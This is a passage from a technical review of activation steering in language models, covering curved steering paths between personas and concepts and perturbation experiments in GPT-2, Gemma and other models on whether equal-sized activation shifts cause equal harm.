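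On three tasks, the paths found in the experiment moved most of the way to the activation curve. Their R², which equals 1 when a path lies exactly on the curve, was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, compared with 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23 for the straight line. For ages, it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line.

Two restrictions made this outcome more likely. The search could change only the first 32 principal components, while the rest of the activation stayed at its natural value, so it couldn't find solutions in most of the space. On every task except weekdays, the search also applied a small penalty to activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints, to avoid what the appendix calls a "high-norm shortcut basin". The need for this penalty suggests that some unusually long activations also produce natural outputs. That would agree with Aparin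 and Gaintseva's finding that extra length does little harm, and it would mean that natural outputs alone don't show that an activation is natural.

In the car network, the reverse search ended at an average distance of 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the test computed its "output", a probability for each position of the car, from the activation's distance to points on the natural curve. Matching natural outputs therefore almost forces the activation back onto the curve.

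### Personas and styles

Weekdays and ages come in a known order, and the model's answer is the concept itself. Refusal and sycophancy have no ordered list of intermediate values to fit a curve through, and they appear over whole paragraphs, not in one token. Wurgaft and colleagues describe both problems as open, so their results don't establish that a curve would help with the behaviours people usually steer.

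In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) steered models between personas along a curved path. They gave three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 character descriptions, asked 40 questions in each role, and averaged the activations for each character. These averages varied along roughly 15 to 23 dimensions. To steer between two characters, they linked each average to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route through this network and smoothed it. At each point on the route they added the corresponding vector to the model's activations, so this was still additive steering.

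Curved steering gave more consistent dialogue than straight-line steering on the quarter of character pairs where the route differed most from a straight line. The consistency scores in Llama were 0.72 and 0.58, and the gaps in Qwen and Mistral were similar. The score measures how alike a character's replies are, so a model that kept repeating itself would also score well. However, three human raters also found the curved version more natural, rating it 3.82 out of 5 against 3.41 for the straight-line version.

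This study is one of the few to report both distance and quality. It scored seven steering methods on how close their intermediate points stayed to observed characters. In all three models, ranking the methods by closeness gives the same order as ranking them by consistency, apart from ties. The usual account predicts this, but seven methods are a small sample, and the methods that follow the data differ from the others in more than closeness.

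All methods did about equally well on the quarter of pairs where the route was nearly straight. However, the ratio used to sort the pairs can be high because of uneven spread as well as curvature, since its route lengths count movement in rare directions as longer and its straight-line distances don't.

How much a curve helps also seems to depend on the concept. *Curveball Steering* (2026) replaces the straight line with a curved path from kernel PCA, a nonlinear form of principal component analysis. It compares four behaviours (power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction) with four tones of writing (humour, sadness, excitement and rudeness). For the behaviours, in Llama-3.2-1B, the suitable steering direction tended to differ more clearly between groups of activations, and the curved method gained more. The tones seem closer to the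 case where one fixed vector suits most tokens. For concepts like these, steering in a straight line probably explains little of the damage from strong steering, and pushing too far in a reasonable direction is a likelier cause.

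## Perturbation studies: whether equally large shifts do equal harm

Repairing steered activations improves the text, but the repair experiments don't show which measure of distance predicts the damage. A measure can predict damage only if shifts of equal size by that measure do roughly equal harm. Researchers have tested this by pushing activations the same distance in different directions and comparing the model's resulting predictions. The effect depends so much on direction that neither the norm ratio nor Mahalanobis distance predicts it well.

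### Edited activations against a natural baseline

Grant and colleagues measured how far three kinds of edit move activations from natural ones. All three come from research that changes activations to learn how a model works:

- adding a mean-difference vector, here one from earlier work on how models link entities to their attributes
- replacing each activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it
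- Boundless DAS, which learns what part of an activation holds a given variable and swaps in that part from a run on another input.

The mean-difference and autoencoder edits used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and DAS used a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. The baseline was the earth mover's distance between two sets of natural activations. For all three edits, the distance between edited and natural activations exceeded this baseline, although such edits can produce the intended behaviour very accurately.

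For the mean-difference edit, the layer with the smallest earth mover's distance wasn't reliably the one where edited and natural activations looked most alike in a two-dimensional plot.

### Large shifts that change nothing

A shift that the next weight matrix W sends to zero does no harm at that step, however large it is. Suppose W has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so it adds the first two coordinates of an activation and copies the third. The activation x = (2, 1, 3) then gives Wx = (3, 3).

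| Shift | Length | Shifted activation | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | (2, 1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (5, −5, 0) | 7.1 | (7, −4, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (5, 5, 0) | 7.1 | (7, 6, 3) | (13, 3) |

The two shifts have the same length. They also have the same Mahalanobis length if the first two coordinates are independent and have equal variance in natural activations. Yet one does not change the output, and the other more than quadruples the output's first entry.

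In a real model, the shift stays in the residual stream, so it can affect the output through any later layer. Grant and colleagues therefore extend the definition from one matrix to everything that follows the edit. Under their definition, a shift is behaviourally null if adding it to any activation in a given set leaves the final output unchanged.

They describe another harmless case, in which later layers respond only to a coordinate's sign. Suppose that in natural activations the second coordinate is 1 when the first is low and 3 when the first is high. An edit that combines a high first coordinate with a second coordinate of 1 creates a pair that never occurs naturally. If later layers use only the sign of the second coordinate, the output stays the same because 1 and 3 are both positive, however large the Mahalanobis distance.

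### The right answer by an unused route

Their harmful case is a small circuit with three neurons, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative. For an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄), the neurons compute:

- neuron 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- neuron 2: h₂ − 0.5
- neuron 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The circuit adds the three outputs and classifies the input as A if the total is above zero. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which should change the classification from B to A.

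| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: both activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both B activations into class A, but one gets there only through neuron 3, which no natural activation switches on, while the other uses neuron 1, as natural A activations do. Both have moved equally far, and each lies 0.5 from the average of class A and 0.87 from the nearest natural A activation, so no measure based on these distances can distinguish the normal computation from the abnormal one.

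The unused route can also change behaviour later. Grant and colleagues add a final layer that chooses between A, B and a third class, C, and a context value that raises C's score. For natural activations, the layer chooses C only if the context value is above 1.25, but for the activation that switches on neuron 3, it chooses C above 0.75. At a value of 0.5, the steered circuit gives the intended answer, A. At 1 it gives C, although every natural activation would still give A or B, so testing only at 0.5 would miss the problem.

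As a check, they project the steered activations back onto the region between the two natural A activations. Neuron 3 then becomes inactive and the total falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. The check is weaker than it seems, because both steered activations project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A, which the circuit doesn't recognise as A. An edit that moved B exactly to A's average would therefore also fail, without any divergence.

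### Training edits to stay close

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the divergence by adding a penalty during training. For each edit, they averaged the natural activations in which every variable has the value the edit should produce. The penalty grows with the distance and the angle between the edited activation and this average. Adding it to Boundless DAS at a small weight lowered the earth mover's distance without making the edits less accurate.

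A modified penalty was tested on a small classifier using artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise. Training edits only to produce the right class gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the meaningful coordinates, compared with 0.007 when training with the penalty alone. The edits were more than 99 percent accurate in both cases.

The penalty also helped when Grant and colleagues trained the edits on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, the distance in training accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on the second group. This is one of the few direct links between measured distance and later failure, but the runs used three different training objectives, and the objective may have affected distance and accuracy separately. The failures were also wrong classes, not bad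 text. Grant and colleagues warn that an unused route may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

### Equal distances in GPT-2

Experiments in language models hold the distance an activation is moved fixed by design. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced activations in the residual stream of GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and compared this with replacing each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original as the reconstruction. Gurnee measured the change in the model's output as the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities before and after the replacement, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ.

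Across 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. When Gurnee edited a single token and looked at that token and the next, the gap remained at least twofold, with one exception, so errors building up across tokens didn't explain it. The gap varied a lot between tokens. Many reconstructions changed the predictions about as much as a typical random point, but many others changed them far more.

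The result could mean that autoencoders make unusually harmful errors or that random points are unusually harmless. Several readers of the post suspected the second explanation. Natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random direction mostly misses the directions where they vary most.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation with better random directions, each the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of natural ones. At equal length, these covariance-matched shifts changed GPT-2 small's predictions more than fully random ones did, and had almost the same effect as differences between two real activations. Compared with either baseline, the autoencoder errors no longer looked pathological, although their effects were closer to the baselines'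 at some layers than at others.

They also found a flaw in an earlier baseline. Some experiments moved an activation x toward another activation y, which removes part of x as well as adding part of y. These shifts changed the output more than equally long shifts that removed none of x. The geometry described earlier probably explains this. Suppose x and y are perpendicular and have length 100. Moving 71 units from x toward y reaches their midpoint, where, after normalisation, the component along x is 71 percent of the activation's length. Moving 71 units at right angles to x instead makes that component 82 percent.

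A newer type of autoencoder is the clearest example of a large shift with little effect. It is trained to produce reconstructions that leave the model's output unchanged, even if they lie far from the original activation. When Lee and Heimersheim scaled its reconstruction errors to various lengths, the model's predictions changed little up to a length of about 50, beyond which the change rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

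### Plateaus and boundaries

The flat start of that curve is common. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the activation of a prompt's last token in random directions, keeping its length constant. When they started from a real activation, GPT-2 small's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by 68 percent of its length. When they started from artificial activations, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed as soon as the rotation began.

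The second result shows a limit of Mahalanobis distance. The artificial activations have the same mean and covariance as real ones, so on average they are the same Mahalanobis distance from the natural mean. The model still responds to them differently, which means the mean and covariance don't capture everything that affects later layers.

Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus from the theory of superposition, which holds that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Each active concept then produces small false readings on the others, and the model needs thresholds to suppress them. If a concept registers only when its reading is above 2.5, a shift of length 10 along one concept's direction gives a reading of 10 and registers. The same length spread evenly over 100 perpendicular concept directions gives each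 a reading of 1, so none registers. Heimersheim and Mendel also caution that the explanation may be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on unfamiliar activations.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped these plateaus between pairs of real activations. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, they moved the last token's activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's in 50 steps. In trained Qwen2 and OLMo models, the output stayed near the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed near the second's. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, while in models with random weights the output changed almost steadily. Results were similar in several other model families but not in Gemma.

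*Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) also found plateaus in GPT-2 Large, with every layer flattening them a little more and sharpening the boundary between them. Holding the attention outputs constant made little difference, but holding the feed-forward outputs constant removed the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave nearly identical curves, so normalisation isn't needed to produce the plateaus.

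These results fit the earlier proposal that a short shift across a boundary matters more than a long one within a region. If steered activations behave the same way, this would help explain why text stays coherent under weak steering and then deteriorates quickly as the steering gets stronger. It doesn't explain why the text becomes garbled, because crossing a boundary in these experiments produces the model's ordinary prediction for another prompt.

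### Six kinds of direction in six models

The largest repeat so far comes from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated last-token activations at layer 2 without changing their length, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Their main question was whether the model is more sensitive to single concept directions than to mixtures of two. They modelled the response to a shift s as

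R(s) = F(w₁|f₁·s|ᵖ + w₂|f₂·s|ᵖ)

where f₁ and f₂ are two perpendicular directions of length 1, the weights w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivity to each, and F is an increasing function. If p = 2 and the weights are equal, only the total length of the shift matters. If p is above 2, splitting a shift between two directions weakens it.

| Direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
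| Mean difference between contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO (trained to change later activations most) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average difference between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

Averages of differences between unrelated activations are the strictest control, because they keep the covariance of natural activations and lack only a shared concept. The result for mean-difference directions also held in five other models, at other layers, and when activations were shifted by adding a vector instead of by rotation.

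A shift along a single direction has a slightly larger effect than an equally long mixture of directions. With two equally sensitive directions and p = 2.42, an even mixture has to be only about 6 percent longer to have the same effect. Sensitivity varied far more, with the least and most responsive directions differing by a factor of up to about 70 in KL divergence.

The advantage of concept directions over random ones also varied across prompts. For wealth and gender, the two concepts Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot in detail, the concept direction had the larger effect at every angle for at least 63 percent of the 30 starting activations.

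They offer two other explanations for their results. Plateaus may reflect a general robustness learned in training rather than error correction. Alternatively, natural activations may lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and later layers may map small departures back onto it. This second explanation resembles the usual account of steering, except that later layers correct small departures.

### Norm ratio and Mahalanobis distance as predictors

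The norm ratio can't explain any of these differences, because it was exactly 1 for every rotated activation while the response varied up to 70-fold.

Mahalanobis distance does depend on direction, but in GPT-2 it ranks random and covariance-matched shifts in the wrong order. In the earlier example, wide axes have a standard deviation of 5 and narrow ones 0.5. If half of the axes are of each kind, a random shift of length 15, which spreads evenly over all the axes, adds about 455 to D² on average. A covariance-matched shift of the same length lies mostly along the wide axes and adds about 18. The fully random shift is therefore far more abnormal by Mahalanobis distance, yet Lee and Heimersheim found that such shifts changed the predictions less.

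The ordering doesn't depend on the example's numbers, because a fully random direction has a larger average Mahalanobis length than a covariance-matched one whenever natural activations spread unevenly. Aparin and Gaintseva similarly found that, in newer models, rotations toward high-variance directions did more damage than random rotations.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with the gains from diffusion repair. In the Gaussian case, repair mostly removes shifts along narrow axes, and removing them should help little if they did little harm. The gains may instead come from moving steered activations back toward natural clusters, which a covariance matrix can't represent.

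The Mahalanobis length sᵀΣ⁻¹s also cannot exactly reproduce an exponent of 2.4 for any choice of Σ, because it is a sum of squares (p = 2). This error is small compared with the 70-fold variation in sensitivity.

However, these experiments measure change rather than harm. A steering vector is supposed to change the predictions, so a sensitive direction may simply be an effective one. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations 30 degrees toward poverty, Gemma wrote a readable passage about a man with no money for food. Most of the experiments also edited one token and looked only at the next prediction or a later activation, whereas steering usually edits every token and the damage builds up over a whole answer. The missing experiment would apply equally long shifts in many directions, let the model write, and compare the quality of texts that express the target concept equally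 strongly.

### Normal output from an abnormal computation

Many different activations on a plateau lead to nearly the same prediction, so the output is a poor test of whether a model is computing normally. For example, the autoencoders trained to preserve a real model's output can produce reconstructions that lie far from the original activation and still give similar predictions. Lee and Heimersheim note that these reconstructions might do so by a different computational path.

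This matters when researchers use steering to study how a model works. If adding an honesty vector makes a model answer honestly, the vector is enough to produce honest answers, but it may do so through neurons that stay inactive when the model is honest without steering, as neuron 3 does in the circuit above. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim make a similar point about their own steering examples, noting that a readable, on-topic effect doesn't establish that a direction is one of the model's features.

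Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence that affects later layers, repeat each test in varied contexts, and check which neurons an edit switches on. Janiak and colleagues found that moving between two natural activations in Qwen2-0.5B switched hundreds or thousands of feed-forward gates while crossing a single boundary in the output, so a change in which neurons are active is ordinary. It is suspicious when an edit switches on neurons, or combinations of neurons, that no natural input with the same output switches on. Liu and Chen therefore compared each neuron's activation with its range on such inputs, though this comparison covers only the inputs the researcher recorded.
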